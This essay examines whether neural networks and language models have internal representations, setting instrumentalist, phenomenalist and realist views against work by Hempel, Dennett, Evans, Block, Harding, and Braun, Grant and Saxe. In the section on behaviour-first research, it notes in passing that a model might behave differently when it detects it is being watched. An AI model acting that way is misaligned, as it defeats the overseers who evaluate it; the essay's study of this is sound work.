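Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but rejected the dilemma, because the dilemma assumes that theories are only for deducing some observations from others. Scientists also use theories for inductive inferences, in which the premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

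His example is a miniature theory of white phosphorus. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer. The theory gives no observable test that guarantees a sample is white phosphorus, so the only observational statements that follow from it are logical truths, and Craig's replacement for it is empty. But a chemist who finds the first five properties in a sample may well conclude by induction that it is white phosphorus, and then deduce from the theory that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

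We can change the theory of N to match. We drop axiom 1, since a network may fail to recognise a Spanish passage, and add that if N represents x as Spanish, it will translate x correctly and recommend a Spanish dictionary to someone who wants to read x. The new theory has no observational consequences either, since it would be true even if N never represented anything as Spanish. But if N has named the language, named a suitable author and translated the passage, we can infer that it probably represents the passage as Spanish, and predict which dictionary it will recommend.

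Hempel's example shows that theoretical terms are useful for more than deduction. An instrumentalist can agree, but she still has to explain why the first three answers are evidence about the fourth. The chemist can explain the similar inference in her own case because she thinks one kind of stuff is responsible for all the symptoms. An instrumentalist might reply that grouping answers in this way has worked well for other passages and other networks. This is reasonable, but if it is right, she could use the track record directly to predict that a network that gives three of these answers will give the fourth. "Represents" would then be a convenient summary of the record. Hempel mentions convenience too, and adds that theoretical terms suggest new lines of research.

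Hempel wasn't an instrumentalist. He thought that asserting that elementary particles exist is the same as asserting that the physical theory of them is true, and that we test this through the theory's observational consequences. But he allowed that someone more scrupulous could treat theoretical terms as meaningless marks that help us get from one observation to another. He added that scientists don't use the terms this way, since they treat theoretical sentences as premises and conclusions like any others.

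### The program that brought its queen out early

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that a designer of chess programs had said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program corresponded to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from many other rules and calculations.

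People use the word "instrumentalist" for at least three attitudes to remarks like this. The strict instrumentalist thinks the remark is only a tool for playing against the program, and that there is no further question of whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formalist version, on which theoretical terms don't refer to anything. On that version, they are symbols in a calculus, and only the observational part of the calculus describes the world. The instrumentalist reading of "represents" is closest to this version.

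According to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which he set out in 1980, claims about unobservable things are true or false in the ordinary way, but people can accept a theory without believing all of it. They need to believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything observable, including what nobody happens to observe. A follower of van Fraassen could rely every day on the claim that N represents the passage as Spanish without ever deciding whether it is true. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) compares this view with the view that a theory's factual content is its Ramsey sentence, and finds that they hardly differ. A Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that fits the observations and contains the right number of unobservable things. So people who believe only the Ramsey sentence, hoping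 to keep some knowledge of what they can't observe, believe little more than van Fraassen requires.

Dennett himself thinks the designer's remark is true, because there is a real pattern in how the program plays. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he suggests that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it. The description may be worth having even if it contains some errors. On this view, the remark about the queen is true of the rival program and false of a program that keeps its queen at home. A strict instrumentalist, by contrast, doesn't think there is a truth of the matter, and a realist requires an internal state with the right content. Dennett is closer to a phenomenalist who judges each answer by how well it fits the rest, except that he also asks how much the attribution simplifies prediction.

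### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a range of different outputs. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three kinds of problem: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average response.

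Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each kind and collected 16 outputs from each model for each case. Three were reports of likelihood, including a numerical probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for the disease. Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, in one prompt they told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, they told it that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, they offered it a bet that would win nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value would start saying yes to all three at the same probability.

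The degree of belief is a number z between 0 and 1, which the researchers infer from the outputs. They assume that it affects decision j as follows:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here a_j = 1 means that the model outputs yes, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A higher z makes a yes more likely. The researchers also assume that the outputs are independent of one another given z, so z has to account for every connection between them. Smolin and Wilder point out that if z could affect the outputs in any way at all, a single number could encode any behaviour. Newman's objection applies to beliefs as much as to relations, and requiring a simple, one-way connection between z and the outputs gives the hypothesis some content.

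They fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others, predicting a model's decisions from its three reports of likelihood and the reports from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

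In a harder test, the researchers replaced the separate α_j and β_j with one rule for all the matched decisions:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

where τ_j is the probability at which the instructions call for a yes. They fitted this rule on two kinds of problem and two of the three ways of wording the decision, and applied it to the third kind of problem with the third wording. For the most capable models it still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. The success is impressive, but the new problems were not entirely new to the observer. She still had to infer z for each case from the model's other answers about that case, and only the rule that leads from z to a decision carried over.

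Hempel's dilemma also seems to arise to some extent for the strongest models. Their stated numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers together. An observer could almost do without z and use the model's own estimate, which is observable. The stated probability was a worse guide in weaker models, which were also sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent decision described in other terms.

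Every prompt in these experiments raised the uncertain question and told the model to reason before answering, so a model might form its estimate only as it writes, like the network that multiplies 17 by 24 only after someone asks for the total. Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that this happens to some extent. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

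Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models. They don't try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Strict instrumentalists and followers of van Fraassen could agree with them too. But the study fits Dennett's view best, because it measures how well one number summarizes many outputs and finds that this works much better for some models than for others.

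### Putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that more research should start from behaviour. They criticise a common method for deciding whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers find a candidate state inside the model, often with a probe, and check whether it meets standards such as tracking the truth and guiding what the model does.

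Friedman and Duede's main objection is that very different states can meet the same standards. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. An engineer may believe that a beam is sound but, when lives depend on it, accept that it is weak. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can vary with the stakes. To tell which a model has, we would have to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what it does. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on true and false sentences can make such fine distinctions. The probe might not even be detecting truth, since most of the true sentences would also be widely believed by experts.

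They compare the situation to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers had neglected behaviour in favour of neural circuits. One example is a fish that senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied its response to signals that cover its whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

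For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They want tests severe enough that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis about it were false. In one study they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models about moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as which kind of cutlery a model picked. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report and act on this finding without assuming that the models have beliefs.

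This argument supports studying models in many different contexts, but it doesn't show that outputs are enough. Researchers could also record activations while changing the stakes, and see whether the state they take to be a belief changes too. In the fish example, studying behaviour helped researchers find an internal mechanism, but didn't replace studying the mechanism itself. Friedman and Duede don't oppose research on the internals of models. They note that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is watching, and warn that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. Their advice is about what to study first, and realists could follow it.

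### Useful methods and true claims

A similar question arises about Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues there announced that they had turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have checkable results. They also recommended trying simple methods before elaborate ones. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate concepts, did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests.

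Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that fully understanding networks is still worth aiming for, and that researchers are making progress by finding simpler circuits that faithfully account for what a network does.

This is a disagreement about how to spend research time, and neither side has to be instrumentalist about representation. Someone can choose a thermometer for its usefulness and still think temperature is real. A realist can likewise judge interpretability methods by their results, and may even regard success on a hard task as evidence that a method has found something the network uses. An instrumentalist can support the ambitious programme if she expects a complete account of a network to give the best predictions in the long run.

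Instrumentalists and realists disagree when a claim is useful for one purpose but not for another. In Anthropic's experiment, the readout was a good predictor of the language of Claude's continuation, but swapping the state behind it didn't change that language. An instrumentalist thinks these results leave nothing more to find out about whether the state "really" represents the language for this task. A realist thinks that someone who concludes from the readout that this state makes Claude continue in Spanish is wrong, and would be wrong even if nobody had ever tried the swap.

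## The realist reading: representation as an internal state that does work

If a claim about what a state does can be false even when nobody has tried changing that state, something inside the network must make the claim false. W. V. Quine questioned claims of this sort in a dispute about grammar, long before language models.

### Quine's challenge

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine considered two sets of grammatical rules that allow exactly the same sentences, so that what English speakers say fits both equally well. Noam Chomsky and other linguists held that speakers nevertheless unconsciously follow one set and not the other. Quine thought this needed explaining. A falling stone fits the law of gravity without following it, whereas a student who has memorised a rule of French grammar and applies it is following the rule. Most native speakers are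 somewhere in between, because they speak correctly but can't state the rules. An account of their unconscious knowledge therefore has to explain what could make one of the two grammars the one they follow.

Quine allowed that there might be an answer, but he said it would have to involve behavioral dispositions beyond the speaker's disposition to accept some sentences and reject others, since both grammars permit the same sentences.

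### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names, such as "a" for John, and ten predicates, such as "F" for being bald. The language has a hundred sentences, each joining a predicate to a name. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms, with one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences.

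Now take two speakers, whom we can call Sid and Wanda. Sid has a hundred dispositions, one for each sentence. When he hears "Fa", he judges that it is true if and only if John is bald, and this has nothing to do with how he responds to "Ga". Wanda has twenty dispositions, one for each word, and they work together. On Evans's definition, she tacitly knows that "a" stands for John if and only if she has a disposition such that, for every predicate φ and property ψ:

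if she tacitly knows that φ applies to exactly the things that are ψ, and she hears the sentence φa, then she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is ψ.

Sid and Wanda agree about every sentence. But suppose each learns an eleventh name, "k" for Kate, by finding out what "Fk" means. Wanda can now understand all ten sentences about Kate, while Sid understands only that one. If an injury destroys Wanda's disposition for "a", she loses ten sentences, whereas Sid could lose just one. Quine asked for this kind of evidence, which concerns what speakers do but goes beyond their present verdicts.

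Evans used "disposition" in a stronger sense, for an underlying state that causes Wanda to respond as she does to all ten sentences containing "a". The patterns of learning and loss are evidence for this state, but Evans didn't think that tacit knowledge consists in them. They can also mislead. For example, Sid might keep his ten separate dispositions about John in the same small part of his brain, so that one injury destroys them all.

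Martin Davies avoided this problem in 1987 by stating the requirement in terms of causes. If a theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state of the speaker must help cause her judgements about all of them. Where the theory has no shared axiom, there should be no such state. Sid fails this test even if his dispositions are next to each other, because each still causes only its own judgement.

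Davies asks in his title whether a five per cent difference can matter. The difference is between the theory with 21 axioms and one with 20, which covers how words combine in its axioms for predicates instead of in a separate axiom. The larger theory is the right one for Wanda only if some further state helps to cause all hundred of her judgements. Her heartbeat also helps to cause them all, but it isn't tacit knowledge of how names combine with predicates. So the state must carry the right content as well as being a common cause of the judgements.

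We can apply this to the two networks that a narrow phenomenalist couldn't tell apart. If passages take the place of names, and questions about their language take the place of predicates, the network with a shared state is like Wanda, and the one with separate machinery for each question is closer to Sid. Claude seems to be a mixture, with one state behind its answers about the language and the author, and something else behind its continuation. (Experiments on damage and relearning can help to tell such networks apart.)

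### Aunt Bertha and the look-up table

Ned Block described an extreme version of Sid in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation. Suppose programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, as Block's Aunt Bertha might. A judge types a line, and the machine finds a conversation on its list that starts with that line and types the next one. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines and types the fourth. It would reply as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for the whole hour. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

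Nobody could build this machine, because even sixteen-token prompts number about 10^80, roughly as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Daniel Dennett defended Turing's conversational test in 1985 and thought merely imaginary machines were no threat to it, because anything that really passed a serious test would need a much cleverer method than a table. Block had anticipated this objection. He was arguing about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to a definition doesn't have to be possible to build. A determined behaviourist can also reply that the machine is intelligent.

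Block and Dennett can both be right. Good answers to enough new questions are excellent evidence that a network is not a lookup table, but that doesn't mean having representations is the same as giving good answers.

It is also not entirely obvious that the table represents nothing. After the judge types in a Spanish passage, the machine is at a certain place in its list, and every later answer about the passage depends on that place. Because the answers have this common cause, the machine is a little like Wanda when we consider only one passage. But nothing in the machine corresponds to being in Spanish in general. The places it reaches after different Spanish passages have nothing in common, except in the minds of the programmers. If the programmers rewrote all the entries after one passage to say "Portuguese", the answers about every other Spanish passage would stay the same.

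Yetman argues against some critics who think real language models are something like tables, which store patterns from the training text and retrieve them with a bit of randomness. A table has no output for inputs unlike those it has stored, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so he looks at cases in which models succeed on new inputs. In one, Li and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. In another, Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty examples that matched numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had shuffled the names at random.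 When they instead rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their relations to one another, the figure was 36%.

These results are evidence against the view that the network looks up its answers in a table of its training data. Block's table has an entry for every possible input, so the results couldn't count against it, but a network with a trillion weights is too small to store 10^80 entries.

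The model might be a table that looks for approximate matches. Yetman considers one that translates English into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has no entry for "kitty", but the word shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten", so the table returns "chaton". He replies that such a table sorts its inputs into groups, and that these groups are plausibly representations of features of the input. This is a good reply to someone who denies that networks have any representations, but it does little to show that the network represents kittens, because the features here are pairs of letters.

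### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three testable conditions for whether a network represents a property Z. Harding divides the network at some layer. The earlier layers turn each input s into a vector of activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. The activations represent Z if they carry information about Z, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z. Harding doesn't claim that these conditions are strictly necessary and sufficient, since theories of representation spell them out in different ways. In a later version of the paper, she adds that people who work on language models could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

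Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt all three conditions. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Both of Evans's theories would be behaviourally faithful to both of his speakers, but only the theory with axioms for words would be explanatorily faithful to Wanda.

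**Information.** The amount of information that activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the passages are in Spanish, H(Z) is one bit, and activations that settle the matter carry one bit of information. Nobody can compute H(Z | h) exactly for a real network, but a probe's average error, measured in the right way, is never lower in expectation than H(Z | h). A successful probe therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information.

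The Spanish claim would fail this condition if no probe could tell Spanish passages from others at the layer in question. That is unlikely, because the input text already carries this information and the layers only have to preserve it. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about the retina, which carries information about which object someone is looking at, though extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. They also warn that if a simple probe fails, the information may still be there in another format. Researchers who want to refute the Spanish claim therefore have to try more than one kind of probe.

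Harding proposes testing whether a network uses information about a property Z by removing that information and seeing whether the network does worse at its task. This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so she uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention must make every successful probe's predictions about Z less certain, provided the probe is of a kind that the later layers could plausibly resemble. It must not affect probes for other properties.

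Harding shows why the second requirement matters with the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us". A model correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". Researchers suspect that it represents "man" as singular, so they remove the information about number, and the model no longer ranks "waves" higher. But they may also have damaged the model's representation of the sentence's structure, in which case the result doesn't show that the model was using the information about number.

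The claim that the model uses the information that the passage is in Spanish would be false if someone removed that information thoroughly and the model did just as well. Anthropic's swap replaced the information rather than removing it, but it suggests that the claim would hold for naming the language and not for continuing the passage. These results are consistent on Harding's account because she treats representation as relative to a task, so the same state can represent Spanish for one task and not for another.

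**Misrepresentation.** A state that can represent something should also be able to misrepresent it. If Claude took a Spanish passage full of Italian place names to be in Italian, we would want to say that some state had misrepresented the language, not just that no state represented it. Harding's test is to correct the state by moving the activations towards what they would be if the model had the language right, leaving everything else alone, and then check whether the output improves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the reverse test, which is to copy information about Z into the activations for an input that lacks Z and check whether the model then makes the corresponding mistake. The French swap is roughly this kind of test, and it succeeded for naming the language. The claim would be doubtful if nobody could produce or correct errors in this way, however well the probes worked.

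Some accounts of information make it hard to explain how a state could misrepresent anything. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, on Fred Dretske's account a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A state that carried the information that the passage is in Italian could then never be wrong. Correlation doesn't require truth in each case, but it has a related problem. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the part of the brain that responds to faces responds in the same way to electric sockets that look like faces. We could say that it mistakes the sockets for faces, or that it represents "face or face-like socket" and is always right. To count the response as a mistake, we have to assume something about what the state is for, such as recognising other people.

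If the Spanish direction is also active for passages in Galician, a closely related language, it may stand for "Spanish or Galician". But training gives us some reason to think it stands for Spanish alone. Training rewards the network for predicting the next token, and the direction makes those predictions worse if it leads to Spanish words in the middle of a Galician text.

Yetman doesn't include misrepresentation among his conditions. He thinks it is a mistake to tie accurate representations to success and inaccurate ones to failure. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if he holds it upside down, and a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that has everything else wrong. These examples are convincing, and they are a problem for Harding's test because correcting a state won't improve the output if the later layers misuse it. But they don't count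 against the condition that misrepresentation be possible, since the driver's map can be wrong about the side streets only because it represents them.

Yetman also objects to relating representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not only from the station to one shopping centre. He therefore requires a state to enable reliable behaviour related to the feature across a range of conditions. If the state works for many questions about language, Anthropic's researchers have shown more by this standard than Harding would credit them with, but the continuation remains an awkward exception.

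### Used by what?

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels, on which a representation carries information, is usable, or is actually used. Each level suits a different kind of question, and they don't intend the levels as a ranking with the real representations at the top. Showing that a later layer could easily read the language of the passage explains how the model might be able to answer questions about it. Explaining how the model does answer them requires showing that it uses the state. A researcher who only wants to build a language detector on top of the model can ignore whether the model uses the state.

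Baker and colleagues also distinguish a state's effects on behaviour from its effects on other parts of the system. A person may hold a phone number in memory and never dial it. The state that holds the number doesn't affect what she does, but it still has effects within her memory. This distinction may be the right way for a realist to think about the case in which Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence. If the state for "orange" at one layer helps produce the state for "fruits" at another, the network is using it, and an intervention could show this even though the output stays the same. If the "orange" state affects nothing, most realists should say that the information was there but that the network didn't represent it in the demanding sense.

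All of these conditions concern properties, such as being in Spanish. David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should also look for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, which concern whole propositions. A direction for "Spanish" may show that the concept is active, but it may be equally active whether Claude believes that the passage is in Spanish, is supposing so for a story, or has the goal of writing in Spanish. Chalmers challenges researchers to develop "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of an AI system's relevant attitudes. Such a record would have to contain more than a list of active concepts.

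Evans gives a reason to think this is a much bigger demand. He denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A rat that avoids a food that once made it sick has a disposition not to eat it. A man who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but he can also warn his friends or serve it to an enemy. A belief can serve many projects, while Wanda's knowledge of "a" serves only her understanding of sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise adds conditions for belief that Harding doesn't need for linguistic properties, including coherence, which means roughly that the model's beliefs should fit together. A state can therefore meet Harding's conditions and be nothing like a belief, and a state that matters for naming a language but not for writing in it is at best a rather limited belief.

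### How much to be a realist about

A realist may claim that a representation has a vehicle (the internal state that carries it), that the vehicle has a causal role, or that it has a definite content. The first claim is the least controversial, since nobody doubts that there is a vector of activations at layer 40, or that its dot product with a given direction has a certain value. Whether that direction plays a causal role is an empirical question that interventions can help answer. The claim about content is more contentious.

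According to Drayson, the philosophers Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini claimed in 2018 that experiments had established that neural representations are as real as neurons, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. For example, some cells in the retina respond to movement in a particular direction. In one experiment on monkeys, researchers electrically stimulated neurons that respond to a certain direction of motion, and the monkeys then moved their eyes in that direction more often. Ian Hacking had made a similar argument for electrons. He wrote "If you can spray them, they are real" after learning that physicists sprayed electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge.

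Drayson replies that representations are still theoretical posits. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, and scientists need a good deal of theory to get from these to neural activity. An electrode in a single cell perhaps lets them observe the activity itself. But to call the activity a representation, they also have to say that it has content and the right function, which they infer from a theory of what representations are. Likewise, a sceptic can accept that stimulating those neurons moved the monkeys' eyes and still deny that the neurons represent motion.

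The first part of this reply doesn't apply to networks, since researchers can record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like, but the second part applies fully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are much more optimistic about finding representations, agree that having all the numbers isn't enough, and compare a network's features to subatomic particles that scientists have to posit before they can find them. Drayson's conclusion is compatible with realism. A scientific realist believes in the things that well-supported theories posit, so she can believe in representations if the theory that includes them explains the network better than its rivals.

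Even when we know what an internal state does, a theory of representation may not settle exactly what it represents. Baker and colleagues mention the part of a frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and sets off its attempts to catch prey. Scientists have known its role for decades but still disagree about what it represents. The Spanish direction has the same problem. We can separate Spanish from Romance languages in general by trying Portuguese, and from accented vowels by removing the accents. Separating "this passage is in Spanish" from "the next words will probably be Spanish" is much harder, because the two nearly always go together in the ordinary text a network is trained on.

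Nicholas Shea's theory of representation could give a single right answer by looking to the state's function. It holds that content depends on the tasks a system performs reliably because selection or learning favoured them. But Harding points out that developers train language models in several stages with different objectives, and it is unclear which should count. Training on prediction supports the claim about the next words, while later training on answering questions may support the claim about the passage.

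Frances Egan thinks we don't need a single right answer. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she discusses David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of processing smooths the pattern of light on the retina and finds where its intensity changes most sharply. In our world, these places usually correspond to the edges of objects. In a world with different lighting, the same mechanism would compute the same mathematical function but might not detect edges. For Egan, the mechanism and the function belong to the scientific theory, while "it represents edges" is a gloss we add to connect the theory to our original question of how people see. A follower of Egan could accept every result about the Spanish direction and regard "Spanish" as a good gloss on what it computes. She could also use "the next words will be Spanish" for purposes where that is more helpful.

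Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks how the idea of representation helps scientists, and sets aside what representation is. Suppose you find a computer on a beach and want to know how it works. You might treat some of its electrical pulses as standing for 1s and 0s, then look for parts that behave like logical operations. This helps you choose a model of the machine, describe its parts conveniently, and see which part should correspond to which piece of the model. Archaeologists did much the same with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies. They understood one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, by comparing it with the uneven motion of the moon. Richmond says his account doesn't depend on whether the device really represents the moon.

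Richmond describes his account as realist, although it sounds like instrumentalism. The causal structure of the device is real, and a model of it can be right or wrong. A claim that the Spanish direction guides Claude's continuation would be just as mistaken for Richmond or Egan as it is for a stricter realist. They disagree with the stricter realist only about contents that no difference in causal structure could separate. If two descriptions of the direction fit every experiment equally well, the stricter realist has to say that at most one is true, and it is hard to see how she could find out which.

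### Representations in the weights

These views also disagree about what it takes for a network to represent something while it isn't running. Wanda still knows what "a" means when she is asleep, and people similarly say that a model stored on a disk represents that "hola" is a Spanish greeting. The phenomenalist can accept this, and would say the same of Block's table. The instrumentalist can accept it if describing the stored model this way helps people predict its outputs or how further training will change it.

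Harding's conditions don't apply directly to weights. Her measure of information compares activations across many inputs, but the weights are the same for every input, so they carry no information about what varies between inputs, and I(Z; h) is zero. A realist can avoid this problem by comparing different networks instead of different inputs. If developers had trained the model on texts in which "hola" was a Portuguese greeting, its weights would have been different, and in this sense the weights carry information about the word.

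On the remaining question of use, a modest realist might require only that the stored weights would produce an active representation meeting the three conditions whenever a suitable input arrived. The standing representation would then be little more than a capacity to form active ones. Yetman's conditions seem to allow something similar, because he asks whether a system can exploit the information in a state, and a map in a drawer can still be used to navigate.

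Evans and Davies would also require something in the weights that helps cause the model's answers whenever the meaning of "hola" matters, whether the model is translating the word, explaining it or using it to greet someone, and that plays no such part when the meaning doesn't matter. A model with separate weights for each task would give the same answers, but it would be like Sid. Egan could accept the same causal facts and call "hola is a Spanish greeting" a gloss on what those weights contribute. Richmond would ask whether thinking of the weights this way leads to a better model of how the network works.

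## What proofs show about inferring internal states from outputs

Evans's two speakers agreed about every sentence but differed inside. Two networks can do the same with only two hidden units each. Each network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In network A the hidden layer is (x₁, 0), and in network B it is (x₁, x₂). Both read only the first hidden unit:

A: (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0) → x₁

B: (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂) → x₁

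A and B produce identical outputs. A probe can recover x₂ perfectly from B's hidden layer by reading the second unit, but it can't recover x₂ from A's unless x₂ is correlated with x₁. So knowing every output of a network isn't enough to determine what can be decoded from its hidden layer.

A narrow phenomenalist thinks that A and B represent the same things, and that neither represents x₂, since no output depends on it. A broad phenomenalist can count the probe's result as a difference between A and B. An instrumentalist will ask whether the difference is useful. It is useful to someone who wants a network that outputs x₂, because changing B's readout weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) produces one, while no choice of readout weights would do this for A. A realist who thinks a network must use what it represents denies that either network represents x₂, because overwriting B's second unit doesn't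 change B's output.

The realist and the narrow phenomenalist agree about this example, but they disagree if we change it slightly. Suppose both networks output x₁ + x₂. The first has the hidden layer (x₁, x₂) and adds the two units in the readout. The second has the hidden layer (x₁ + x₂, 0) and reads the first unit. Only the first network has a hidden unit that carries x₁ and affects the output by doing so. The realist should therefore say that only the first network's hidden layer represents x₁, which nobody could learn from the outputs.

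### An elephant in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much freedom there is. They mainly study networks with two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them, so that the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, which means that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

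W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the old output, for every possible x. But the hidden layer has changed from h to Qh.

For example, let Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). Give network B the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its hidden vectors equal its inputs, so their dot product is 0 and the angle between them is 90 degrees. After we insert Q, the hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1 and an angle of 45 degrees. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often use measures like these to judge which inputs a network treats as similar, and here they would get different answers for two networks that give the same output for every input.

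The same Q also makes the output depend on the unit that carries x₂. B's hidden layer is now (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and its readout weights are (1, −1), so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, which is x₁ again. The network still doesn't seem to use the information about x₂, because all it does with x₂ is cancel it out. A realist who looks at the whole layer will point out that changing x₂ in both units at once leaves the output the same. But a realist who looks at one unit at a time will think the network does use x₂, because overwriting the second unit alone produces a wrong answer.

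In larger networks, the hidden vectors can be almost anything, even when the outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues studied a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but give the items hidden vectors that form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The similarities between those vectors had nothing to do with the hierarchy.

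They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classification of any training image. Preserving classifications is easier than preserving exact outputs, but some changes to nonlinear networks preserve exact outputs too. For example, adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero leaves the outputs unchanged, whatever the units' incoming weights. Braun and colleagues call these "nuisance" neurons, and the second unit of network B is one of them.

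### What damage shows that outputs don't

Real networks don't usually contain elephants. Braun and colleagues ask whether some practical advantage could explain this, and consider three candidates.

The first is good performance on new examples. In a linear network this depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves alone, so it can't favour one hidden layer over another. The second is robustness to noise in the inputs. If the noise has variance σ², the expected error is

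(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + c

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and c doesn't depend on the noise. This also involves only the product. The third is robustness to noise in the weights. With suitably scaled noise, and with the P training inputs as the columns of a matrix X, the expected error is

(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

The two layers affect this error separately. Braun and colleagues prove that in the networks that minimise it, the training data determine all the dot products between hidden vectors, so these networks' hidden layers can differ only by rotations and reflections.

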